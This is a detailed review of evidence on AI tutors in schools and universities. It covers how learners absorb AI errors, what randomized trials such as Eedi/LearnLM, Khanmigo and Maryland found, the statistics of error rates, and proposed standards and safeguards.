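Experiments outside education show that people can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an earlier study in which participants classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease with help from a biased AI, then showed the same bias when working alone, although the task was easy and the errors were noticeable. That AI always erred in the same direction. The strongest models' remaining mistakes also tend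 to recur on every try, so learners may be more likely to keep making them than mistakes that vary between tries.

### Trust, warnings and stated doubt

Students often express doubts about AI but use it anyway. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 67% of physics students agreed more strongly that a language model's help could give them false confidence than that an instructor's help could. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) offers a possible explanation, though it interviewed only eight students. They trusted human experts more, but relied on AI because it was always available and they didn't have to fear being judged.

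A fluent explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an AI gave suggestions to people judging whether tutors had praised students appropriately. When the AI also gave written reasons, people accepted more of its suggestions, both correct and wrong. Novices were especially likely to follow it when it was wrong. Tutors mostly produce explanations, so this problem is hard to avoid.

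Some children consider a chatbot trustworthy even when it gives wrong answers. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 young people build their own chatbots. Those aged 10 to 13 made theirs sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did. Some of the younger group built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do.

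The usual remedy is a line under the chat box warning that the AI can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a warning with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising equations. Some students were told that the tutor could make mistakes, while others were told only to read its messages carefully. The warned students asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The warning did not significantly change the students' error rate or the time they took.

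Students who were warned that the tutor might be wrong asked it for more help, which is surprising if they were trying to avoid its mistakes. Perhaps the warning made them less sure of their own work. The tutor never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether warned students catch more of them.

In the medical task, warnings made Vicente and Matute's participants less likely to pick up the AI's bias, and emphasising how often the AI was wrong worked better than emphasising how often it was right. But even warned participants made more mistakes with the AI than people who worked without it.

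The tutor could also express doubt in its replies. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. This is unsurprising, because students can't tell which replies to check if every reply expresses doubt. Doubt would be more useful if the tutor expressed it mostly when it was wrong. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic, and companies can easily provide them.

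### How do people and textbooks compare?

Human tutors make mistakes too, and textbooks have misprints. No More Marking, an education company, says that textbooks and older tutoring programs have error rates at or near zero, but gives no measurements to support this. The planted-error experiments had no human tutors for comparison, so they can't show whether a person would have misled learners less.

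Human tutors can't be assumed to be perfect either, and two studies give a rough idea of how often people err. In the test by Yang and colleagues, human experts got about 3% of the steps wrong, though a tired tutor with a student waiting might do worse. In medicine, *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* found that 17% of experts' answers to patients' questions were wrong or lacked key information, compared with 5% of chatbots' answers, though surgery is very different from algebra homework.

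Textbook errors are also easier to correct than a chatbot's. Every reader sees the same error, so a teacher will probably find it and warn the class. A chatbot's mistake may appear in one private conversation that no teacher reads.

### Can a wrong answer teach?

A tutor's errors might do some good, because finding a mistake can be good practice. Nagashima and colleagues cite earlier research in which students who corrected faulty solutions understood the ideas better than students who saw only correct ones.

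*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) tested how wrong feedback affects learners by randomly assigning 252 of them to four groups. On twelve mathematics problems, one group received feedback that was always right, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received feedback that was always wrong, and one received none.

Learners who received only wrong feedback improved significantly more than those who received none, as did learners who received only correct feedback. The learners who received only wrong feedback were also more confused and spent longer on the task. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems.

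The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain. With about 63 learners per group, the study could have missed a real benefit, but the result is a reason not to expect mixed feedback to teach in the same way. Learners can soon work out that a tutor is always wrong, but when it is wrong only some of the time, they have to judge each message separately. Learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognising faulty feedback. The first and last tests used identical questions, so the gains may not carry over to new problems.

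Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, found a smaller benefit. People who saw incorrect explanations from a model learned more than people who saw only the correct answer, but less than people who saw correct explanations. The incorrect explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. They may have helped because the rest of the method was sound, in which case learners didn't need to spot the error. A wrong rule, like the one for the inequality, would not help in this way.

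Students have little reason to look for mistakes when a tutor is wrong in 2% of its messages, so they will probably get few of these benefits. A teacher can provide the benefits more safely by telling students that a solution contains an error. For example, a teacher could write, "This solution says x > −3. Try x = 0 and find what went wrong." That could teach the sign rule to the same student whom the tutor's message would mislead.

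## Do students taught by these models learn more?

Some students taught by these models do learn more. The clearest gains come from trials in which a teacher or the software brought the tutor into the lesson at a set moment. Where schools only made a tutor available, most students barely used it, and any gains were small and may have come from other parts of the program. One university trial found lower grades, though the tutor probably didn't cause them. The tutors' factual mistakes don't seem to be the main reason for any of the disappointing results, but a trial's average score is a poor way to detect the harm those mistakes do.

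### Trials that brought the tutor to the student

The most detailed favourable result comes from Eedi, a mathematics platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received help and then tried the same question again.

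The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to prewritten hints and 74 to live text chat. They then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained for teaching. Seventeen experienced teachers checked LearnLM's drafts and could edit or replace them.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second try | Right at some point in the unit | Right on the first question of the next unit |
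| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| Supervised LearnLM | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 66.7% | 25% |

The last column is the best measure of learning, because students answered a new question on a new topic before getting any help with it. On this measure, students taught by LearnLM scored 5.5 percentage points higher than those taught by human tutors, or about one more right answer in every 18 units. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was really ahead. The trial is good evidence that a supervised model taught about as well as a person, and weaker evidence that it taught better. LearnLM almost certainly taught better than the prewritten hints.

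The teachers approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts after changing at most two characters, typically to remove an emoji. When they later reviewed the drafts they had edited or rewritten, they found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. This count leaves out any errors the teachers missed, so the true rate may be higher. It is probably still low, because the teachers' task was to judge each message, and people catch far more mistakes when they are looking for them.

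Eedi also made the task much easier than ordinary homework help. The prompt included the text of the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. LearnLM only had to choose the help and put it into words, because the platform had already done the reading, solving and diagnosis, where models make many of their mistakes. An error rate of 0.1% under these conditions is weak evidence of how reliable a model would be if it started from a photo of a student's working.

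The teachers mostly intervened for other reasons. About 44% of their edits, affecting one in nine drafts, changed the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the student had lost patience, or had found the answer and wanted to move on, and without a teacher's review the student would have received those messages.

The trial also can't show what months with either tutor alone would do, because students in the chat group had sessions of both kinds. Some teachers picked up ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the measured gap between LearnLM and the teachers is smaller than the real one.

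*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published by Cambridge University Press & Assessment on 1 December 2026, reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. This need not contradict the Eedi result, because a teacher supervised LearnLM and could step in when a student got frustrated. If the AI was largely accurate, its weakness was probably in choosing what help to give or in keeping the student engaged.

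### When students have to ask for help

On Eedi, a chat began because the student had made a mistake. With most products, the student has to ask for help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested one of these, Khan Academy with its tutor Khanmigo, over two school years with about 2,500 students in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. All the students had fallen behind in mathematics and attended remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, scheduled daily. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, where students could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades continued with their usual remedial work.

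The program raised mathematics scores by 0.02 SD in the first year, a gain that could be due to chance, and by 0.084 SD in the second. The average gain over both years was about 0.06 SD. The effect is small, but Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 SD.

Did the AI tutor contribute to the gain? The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so Oreopoulos and Low compared their results with an earlier study of practice on Khan Academy alone. It estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice in a year, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that used their time most efficiently. Students in the Tennessee program practised for about 11 hours in the second year, so practice alone would predict a gain between

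11 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD

and

11 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD

The measured gain of 0.084 SD is within that range. Khanmigo may have added a little, but the scores are not evidence that it did. Barshay (2026) concludes in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the tutor "didn't add anything". That is a reasonable guess, but the trial can't prove it.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, emphasizes a larger figure, 0.14 SD. Many students left the remedial program once their scores improved, so this figure estimates the effect for those who stayed the whole second year. It is a fair estimate of what a full year of the program might do, but it assumes that students stopped benefiting as soon as they left, and it may be too high if they kept some of the benefit. It also measures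 the effect of the whole program rather than the AI tutor.

The chat records make low use the most likely reason that Khanmigo had little effect. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages with exercises for 563 students in the second year. Almost all of them (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When students did send a message, it seldom contained any mathematical thinking:

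| What the student sent | Share of messages |
| --- | --- |
| A short answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or another minimal reply | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The first row is ambiguous. When a tutor asks "What is 6 times 8?", the natural reply is just a number, so a short answer may only show that the student was cooperating. But some students clearly saw no point in the exchange. One asked for the answer, saying there was no reason to redo a question they had already got wrong.

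This looks like the pacing problem that the teachers on Eedi dealt with by hand. A tutor that withholds the answer and asks another question follows sound teaching advice, but students may respond by closing the chat. Factual errors are a much less likely explanation, because a tutor can't mislead students in conversations they never start. The loss of other study time isn't a good explanation either, because attendance was the same in both groups and most comparison classes also used practice software for at least part of their sessions.

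Earlier trials with larger gains largely removed students' choice about whether to use the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools, where students who used a mathematics tutor called Rori in two school sessions a week gained about 0.36 SD more than others. In another trial, Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson in class and one with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Tests taken straight after the lessons showed that they learned roughly twice as much from the tutor. These trials show what students can learn when they use a tutor, but not how many would choose to use one.

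Making students use a tutor after each mistake may not be enough either. Oreopoulos and colleagues tried this in one class in the same district. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Students in two other American school districts used an AI reading tutor even less. The tutor's provider recommended at least 30 minutes a week, and the schools aimed for two 30-minute sessions. Students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. The researchers had randomly assigned some students a helper. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and older students who read well in the other, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). They increased use but did not raise reading scores.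 Because students used the tutor so little, the study provides almost no evidence about whether it teaches well.

Students made more use of Goblins, a mathematics tutor they can talk to aloud. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, whose teachers could assign them Goblins problems during the 2025–26 school year. About half solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

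This comparison is only correlational. Students who did more problems may have been more motivated, and would then have scored higher even without Goblins. Differences between teachers could matter too, since some assigned it to whole classes and others skipped it. How much students used Goblins is more encouraging. Teachers chose the problems, the tutor spoke several languages, and a cartoon version of the students' own teacher could talk with them. But the standard for usage was low, and only 6% of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common target for educational software.

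### Lower grades at a university

At the University of Maryland, students with access to an AI assistant got worse grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors there in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to add the assistant to their course websites, while the others taught as usual. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and looked up passages from the course materials before answering.

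Where both groups taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, but the statistical evidence for this difference is weak (P < 0.10). The original abstract of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, published in October 2026, gave only the 0.37 SD figure. Students with access also participated much less in online quizzes, discussions and assignments (0.90 SD). Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have replaced other studying.

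Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that hardly anyone used it. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant could lower grades only by being used, the whole loss would have to come from these few students. Their average loss would be

0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

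A loss of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%. A few chats with a study assistant can't plausibly cause a drop that large. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the tool but never used it, so neither wrong answers from the assistant nor students relying on it instead of studying can explain the result.

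The assistant also did little tutoring. It answered questions directly by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. In about 74% of requests, students asked for information, explanations or solutions, while in 0.7% they asked for feedback on their own work.

Two explanations remain. One is chance differences between instructors, who decide how strictly to grade and how many online activities to set. Random assignment evens these out over many instructors, but with 15 on each side, a few strict markers or courses with little online work could produce a large gap. The other is that offering the assistant changed behaviour in a way that didn't depend on using it. For example, an official chatbot might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework. Liu and colleagues advise readers to take the wider use of AI at the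 university into account.

Bartanen argues that readers could reasonably dismiss the findings just because students used the tool so little. That is a little too strong, because if the second explanation is right, the loss is real and matters to any university planning to offer such a tool. But the trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades. Liu and colleagues also estimate that students whose parents had not been to university lost more than twice as much as the others, but that estimate has the same problem as the main result.

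### Better evidence of displaced study

A study of adaptive mathematics homework software shows more clearly how AI can displace practice. Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe it in a November 2026 Stanford University review of the research. Some practice problems consisted of text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, while others used graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT was released, students began to spend less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests, where they could not easily use AI, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems.

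This was not a randomised trial, but the comparison is a good one because a general decline in effort, or a weaker group of students, would have affected both kinds of problem. The pattern makes sense if students used a chatbot for the problems it could solve and then knew less about those topics. This would harm their learning even if the chatbot made no mistakes.

Other studies in the review had similar results. Brazilian undergraduates who had AI help with a presentation finished sooner but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the programming task but showed limited understanding of the code. American college students who mostly used AI to draft essays wrote better essays with it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it.

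These results also help explain why similar chatbots can help some students and hurt others. In two of the newer studies, American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. In the Turkish trial, students with a plain chatbot mostly asked for answers and then did worse. The difference was probably whether students used the chatbot to understand the material or to get the work done. However, the evidence for this is exploratory, because students chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning from the start.

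### What the wider research adds

The Stanford team's collection of research on AI in education held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. Only 52 met the team's standard for showing that AI caused an effect, and 42 of these concerned tools for students. Most of the others describe a product, survey users or compare groups that differed from the start, so they can't show whether students learned more because of the AI.

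Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to learn than when they use it to produce work, although neither kind of use consistently improves learning. In several studies, students gained from AI tutors, study tools and general chatbots. In several others, they learned no more from AI than from ordinary reading material or standard practice software. Tools made for education did not always work better than general-purpose chatbots.

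The choice of comparison probably accounts for some of this disagreement. LearnLM raised success on the next topic by ten points compared with prewritten hints and by about five compared with human tutors. In Tennessee, many students in the comparison group were already using good practice software. Oreopoulos and Low point out that earlier programs without AI also had their largest effects where they replaced especially weak teaching. A large gain in a school with few resources is therefore a poor guide to how much the same tutor would help in a well-equipped one.

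Many of the studies tested students right after the conversation, when they could still remember it. A few found that the gains lasted for three days to a week, but none shows whether they last for months. This is a serious gap because students mostly prepare for exams that are weeks or months away.

Students' opinions can't replace such tests. In several studies, people enjoyed AI support or found the work easier but did not learn more. Students may therefore rate a new tutor highly in a school survey even if it doesn't teach them anything.

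The review has some bias. It draws mainly on papers posted before peer review, and a language model did the first round of screening, so it may have missed relevant studies. Most of the newer evidence comes from universities, and much of it concerns science and computing rather than school mathematics or reading. The review covers papers only up to June 2026, so the Tennessee and Maryland trials are not among the 52. Adding them would make the overall results somewhat less favourable, mainly because of the Tennessee trial, which was much larger and longer than most earlier trials.

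Together, the trials suggest that an AI tutor can help students learn when an adult or the software makes sure they work with it, especially compared with a fixed hint. There is much less evidence that a general chatbot helps students who use it at home and decide alone when to ask for help and how much of the answer to read, which is how many students use these models.

### How an average can hide harm

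Suppose a trial has only two students in each group. The students without the tutor score 40 and 60, and those with it score 45 and 65. The tutored group is 5 points ahead on average, and it is natural to assume that everyone gained 5 points. But the same scores could have come about in another way:

| Student | Score without the tutor | Score with it, if everyone gains | Score with it, if one student loses |
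| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| Stronger | 60 | 65 | 45 |
| Average | 50 | 55 | 55 |

In the last column, the tutor raised one student's score by 25 points and lowered the other's by 15. The researchers can't tell the two cases apart, because no student takes the test both with and without the tutor. Adding students makes the average more precise but does not solve this problem.

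Researchers can check whether effects differ for subgroups, such as weaker students or those from poorer families. In Tennessee they found no clear differences, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out only large ones. Researchers can detect harm this way only if it is related to a characteristic they recorded, so they can miss harm to a student who happened to receive a wrong rule for inequalities one evening.

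Harm from errors is also likely to be too rare to show up in the average. If a tutor's mistakes leave 2% of students with a misconception that lowers their test scores by 0.5 SD, the average falls by

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD

The second-year estimate in Tennessee had a standard error of 0.041 SD, so a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 SD or more. If a tutor set some students back by 0.5 SD each, about one student in six would have to be affected for the average to fall by 0.08 SD. A trial can therefore find a gain, or no effect, even when the tutor misleads dozens of its students.

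This is a reason for researchers to read the chats as well as the scores. They could extend the Turkish trial's check on the chatbot's mistakes to real conversations by finding the messages that contained errors and checking how the students who saw them answered related questions later. The result would still be uncertain if there were few mistakes, but it would be based on students who had seen them.

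### Will the results hold for the next model?

All of these trials tested models that are now old. LearnLM ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and by the time the results came out, Google was already recommending Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. The Maryland assistant used GPT-4o, from 2024, and the Tennessee trial used a 2023 version of Khanmigo. Companies replace their models faster than anyone can run a careful trial, so results on learning will nearly always come from an earlier product.

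Newer models make fewer mistakes in mathematics, but using them would probably have changed the results very little, since errors don't seem to have caused them. More accurate answers won't help students who never open the chat. TutorBench showed that models can improve greatly at exams and hardly at all at tutoring, so a school can't assume that a better problem-solver will be a better teacher. A new model may also write longer replies or give away more of the solution, so a product that worked well in a trial could become worse without any change to its name or appearance.

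Better models may even lead students to replace more of their own studying with chatbot use. Students on the adaptive mathematics platform kept practising graph problems partly because these were hard to enter into a chatbot. Current models can read most ordinary graphs from a photo, so that obstacle has largely gone.

Findings about how students behave are more likely to last than the exact size of a gain, but even they depend on the product's design. Barshay reports that Khan Academy has now changed Khanmigo to appear automatically when a student gets a problem wrong. This may not make students use it more. Khan Academy began opening the chat window by default in January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. But students still had to start those conversations, whereas the new version responds to a particular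 mistake, much as Eedi did. Khan Academy also plans to count problems that students redo with Khanmigo's help towards finishing an exercise. That would give students a reason to use it, though some may click through the conversation just to get the credit.

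## What standard should a model meet before it teaches?

The right standard depends on who will catch the model's mistakes. A model that drafts messages for a teacher to review can be allowed more errors than one that a beginner uses alone at home. Official rules in England and the European Union set no maximum error rate for either use, so a school that wants a limit has to choose one and test for it. This is hard because errors add up over a year even at a low rate, and measuring a low rate takes thousands of messages.

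### How small error rates add up

If each message has a chance e of containing an error, and errors occur independently, a student who reads n messages will see at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For a session of 30 messages, and a year of 30 such sessions, this gives:

| Error rate per message | Chance of an error in one session | Chance of an error in a year | Average number of errors in a year |
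| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 26% | over 99.9% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 59% | 0.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 9% | 0.09 |

A tutor that is right 999 times in 1,000 will probably show a regular user at least one mistake a year. The harm depends on whether the mistake is a slip or a false rule.

In practice, a model's errors are not independent, because messages on the same topic are subject to the same misunderstandings. A model that misreads one kind of graph will misread it for every student who sends one. Errors can also carry over from one message in a chat to the next.

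Suppose a tutor covers 20 topics equally often. It makes no mistakes on 19 of them, but 20% of its messages about inequalities are wrong. Its average error rate is 1%, and the formula predicts an error in 26% of sessions. If each session covers one topic, the true figure is about 5%, because only the sessions on inequalities contain errors. But those sessions average six errors each, and a student who struggles with inequalities may have several such sessions in a row.

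The average error rate overstates how many students meet an error and hides how badly the tutor misleads those who do. A supplier should report error rates by topic and by whether the question was typed or photographed. A school could then switch the tutor off for topics where it often makes mistakes, such as inequalities, and keep it for the rest.

### How many messages does a test need?

A tester who finds no errors in n messages can't conclude that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below e, the tester needs enough messages to bring that chance down to 5%:

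n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3 / e

It takes about 300 messages without an error to rule out an error rate of 1%, about 3,000 to rule out 0.1% and about 30,000 to rule out 0.01%. A teacher who tries 20 questions and finds no mistakes has only ruled out error rates above about 14%.

A single error in the 3,000 messages raises the number needed to about 4,700, so good tutors would often fail the 3,000-message test. A tutor with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the ceiling, would get through 3,000 messages without an error only 22% of the time. Even a tutor at a tenth of the ceiling would fail about one test in four.

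Clustering makes the numbers worse. Statisticians correct for it by dividing the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of messages in each chat and r is the correlation between errors in the same chat. If 3,000 messages come from 100 chats of 30, and r is 0.1, they are worth only about 770 independent messages. Finding no errors would then rule out rates above 0.4%, not 0.1%. Many short chats on different topics are better evidence than a few long ones.

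Published evidence does not meet this standard. Teachers found five errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, but the true error rate could be as high as about 0.3%, even if they missed none and the errors were independent.

### A fixed ceiling

The simplest standard is a maximum error rate for every tutor, such as one serious error per 1,000 messages. Parents and schools could compare products without knowing how any of them works, and a supplier couldn't excuse a bad result by pointing to a worse alternative. A maximum also suits beginners, who can't tell a true rule from a false one and so need someone else to limit the number of false rules in advance.

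The difficulty is choosing the number. A school that accepts one serious error per student per year of 900 messages, on average, can set the ceiling at 0.11%. If it wants no more than a 5% chance of any serious error in the year, the ceiling is

1 − 0.95^(1/900) ≈ 0.0057%

or one message in about 17,500. A tester would need some 53,000 messages without an error to confirm it. Both aims sound reasonable, but one is about 20 times stricter than the other.

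A limit on errors can also reward a tutor for saying very little. For example, a program that answered every question with "What do you think?" would make no false statements but teach almost nothing.

A strict standard could hurt students who have no tutor. If no product can prove that it qualifies, the school will offer nothing, and those students will probably use a free chatbot that nobody has tested.

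### As good as the help a student would otherwise get

One view is that a model is good enough to teach once it is at least as good as the help it replaces. Human tutors make mistakes too, and many students have no tutor, so demanding more would deny students something better than what they have now.

Waiting for better models has a downside for pupils who can't afford a private tutor. In England, 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils achieved at least a grade 5 in both English and mathematics in 2024–25, compared with 52.8% of other pupils, according to Schools Week's *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*. Lack of tutoring explains at most part of that gap, but private tutoring can cost hundreds or thousands of pounds a year, according to the British government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* (2026).

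Parity is a demanding standard when a student has a good human tutor. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports on a study in which one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. This is probably the study that Cambridge University Press & Assessment announced the same day. A model like that would not reach parity for this student even if all its mathematics were correct.

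The standard is much lower for a student who would otherwise have no tutor, but the model must still be better than nothing. That means students can do more after using it, which takes a trial to establish. Showing that most of the model's messages are true isn't enough. A student who is stuck on an inequality at least knows they are stuck, while one who has learned a false rule doesn't know anything is wrong.

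The weakest part of this position is that it allows a worse tutor for poorer students because they have less to lose. It also doesn't protect beginners very well. A chatbot can do more harm than a human tutor with the same error rate, because a human who teaches a wrong rule may notice it in next week's homework and correct it, while a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh probably won't.

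A school can't easily check whether a model is as accurate as a human tutor. Researchers have rarely measured how many false statements human tutors make per message, so nobody knows what rate a model would have to match.

### A standard that rises as supervision falls

Under the third approach, a model starts with close supervision and gets more freedom as evidence builds up. The limit applies to the harm rate, which counts only errors that nobody catches.

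Suppose a school will accept one uncaught serious error per 1,000 messages. The model's own error rate can then be:

| How students use the tutor | Share of errors caught | Highest error rate for the model | Messages without an error to confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A teacher checks each message first | 90% | 1% | 300 |
| In class, with a teacher who reads some of the chats | 50% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
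| A beginner alone at home | 15% | 0.12% | 2,500 |

The 90% is close to how often engineering students caught wrong solutions when asked to judge them, and the 15% comes from learners who used a chatbot with planted errors. The 50% is a guess. A school could reasonably set a stricter target for the last row, because probably no one will correct the beginner later.

Supervised use also produces the evidence for the next stage. If 30 students each exchange 30 messages with the tutor per session, a teacher will have checked 3,600 messages after four sessions. No school could write that many realistic test questions in the same time. The Tony Blair Institute's *Generation Ready* proposes a permanent network of schools, developers and researchers that would test tools in short cycles. Such a network could collect this evidence for many schools at once.

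One good objection is that supervision takes staff, and students who lack a tutor often lack a supervisor too, so they may reach the last stage long after everyone else. Homework clubs could help, because one adult could read the chats of a whole room. Some tutors also worry that AI tools will lack human oversight. Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that they want the government to consult them before it introduces AI tutoring for this reason.

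Downes (2026), in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, summarizes a research article in which Ben Williamson, who studies education policy, makes a more basic objection. England's policy moves from a prototype to a pilot to a standard model for schools nationwide. Williamson argues that this treats AI tutoring as a settled aim, although the technology is contested and deserves wider democratic debate. In any staged scheme, if a pilot can only lead to a larger pilot, its results can't affect the decision to continue, so a school or government should state beforehand what result would make it stop.

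Staged use still handles the two difficult cases best. It gives the student with no tutor some help early on, if someone can supervise it, and sets the strictest limit for the beginner working alone. It also uses the other two approaches, because each stage needs a ceiling and a comparison with other help is the right way to judge whether students learn.

### What do safeguards remove?

Companies can reduce errors without waiting for a better model. Each safeguard deals with particular failures and leaves others untouched.

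| Safeguard | What it removes | What still gets through | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | Wrong answers to problems in the key | Misread working, wrong diagnoses, questions from elsewhere | Someone has to write and check the key |
| Code for calculation | Arithmetic slips | Wrong equations and misread numbers | A short delay and a little computing |
| Human review | Errors of most kinds, and badly paced help | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | Staff time, and waiting for a reply |

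An answer key costs little for a publisher that already has one. It suits a tutor that sets its own exercises, as Eedi's does, but it is useless when a student brings a worksheet from another source. A key can also make a tutor too rigid. In the logic-tutoring test, models that had the expert's next step often rejected valid steps that differed from it. The key should therefore list several acceptable methods, which makes it more expensive to produce.

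Using code for calculations probably helps most with the small models behind free services. Code is more useful for checking an answer than for calculating one. If the tutor claims that −2x > 6 gives x > −3, a program can try x = 0, find that it doesn't satisfy the original inequality, and block the message. This check catches mistakes caused by a false rule as well as careless slips. However, a program that solves the wrong equation will confirm the wrong answer, so it must be given the original question rather than the model's version of it.

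Human review is the only one of the three that can catch a hint that is true but unhelpful. It needn't cost as much as human tutoring. If checking takes 15 seconds per message, 900 messages take

900 × 15 / 3,600 = 3.75 hours

or £75 per student per year at £20 an hour. That counts only the reading. Someone also has to be available when the student is working, which for homework means evenings.

Reviewers probably get careless. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct messages in a row may hardly read the next one. The school can measure this by adding a few messages with known errors and checking what share the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops 60% of them rather than 90%, the highest acceptable error rate for the model in the table above falls from 1% to 0.25%.

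In the LearnLM trial, teachers reviewed every message from the AI and changed nearly a quarter of them, so the trial supports the use of a supervised tutor. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", which the trial doesn't support.

Tutor CoPilot, described in the same research notes, leaves a human tutor in charge by suggesting three replies that the tutor can choose from, edit or regenerate. In a spring 2024 trial with 1,000 elementary school students, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to nine points for students of less experienced or lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool were also more likely to ask students to explain their thinking. But this arrangement needs as many tutors as before, so it doesn't help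 students who don't have one.

### What do the rules require?

England has the most detailed official standards for AI in schools of those considered here. Its Department for Education expects products to "consistently perform as intended" and suppliers to test new versions and models before release (*Generative AI*, 2026). It also wants testing with a realistic range of users, and evidence for any claim about what a product can do. But the section on testing gives no error rate, sample size or number of repeated tries, so suppliers can decide for themselves what counts as consistent.

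The standards are much more specific about hints. A product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. It should ask students to suggest a first step or explain what they understand so far, offer partial help, and show the full solution only after they have made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often students ask it to do the work for them.

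The evidence from Turkey supports most of this, since students there did worse after getting answers on request. The rule on worked examples may be too strict for beginners, who often learn well by studying a complete solution to a similar problem. Students may also abandon a tutor that keeps asking questions, as many did in Tennessee.

The standards also cover tutors that seem human. The department expects products to avoid phrases such as "I think", and names or characters that suggest a person, except in short role-play with a teaching purpose. A cartoon version of a student's own teacher, like the one in Goblins, would probably not comply.

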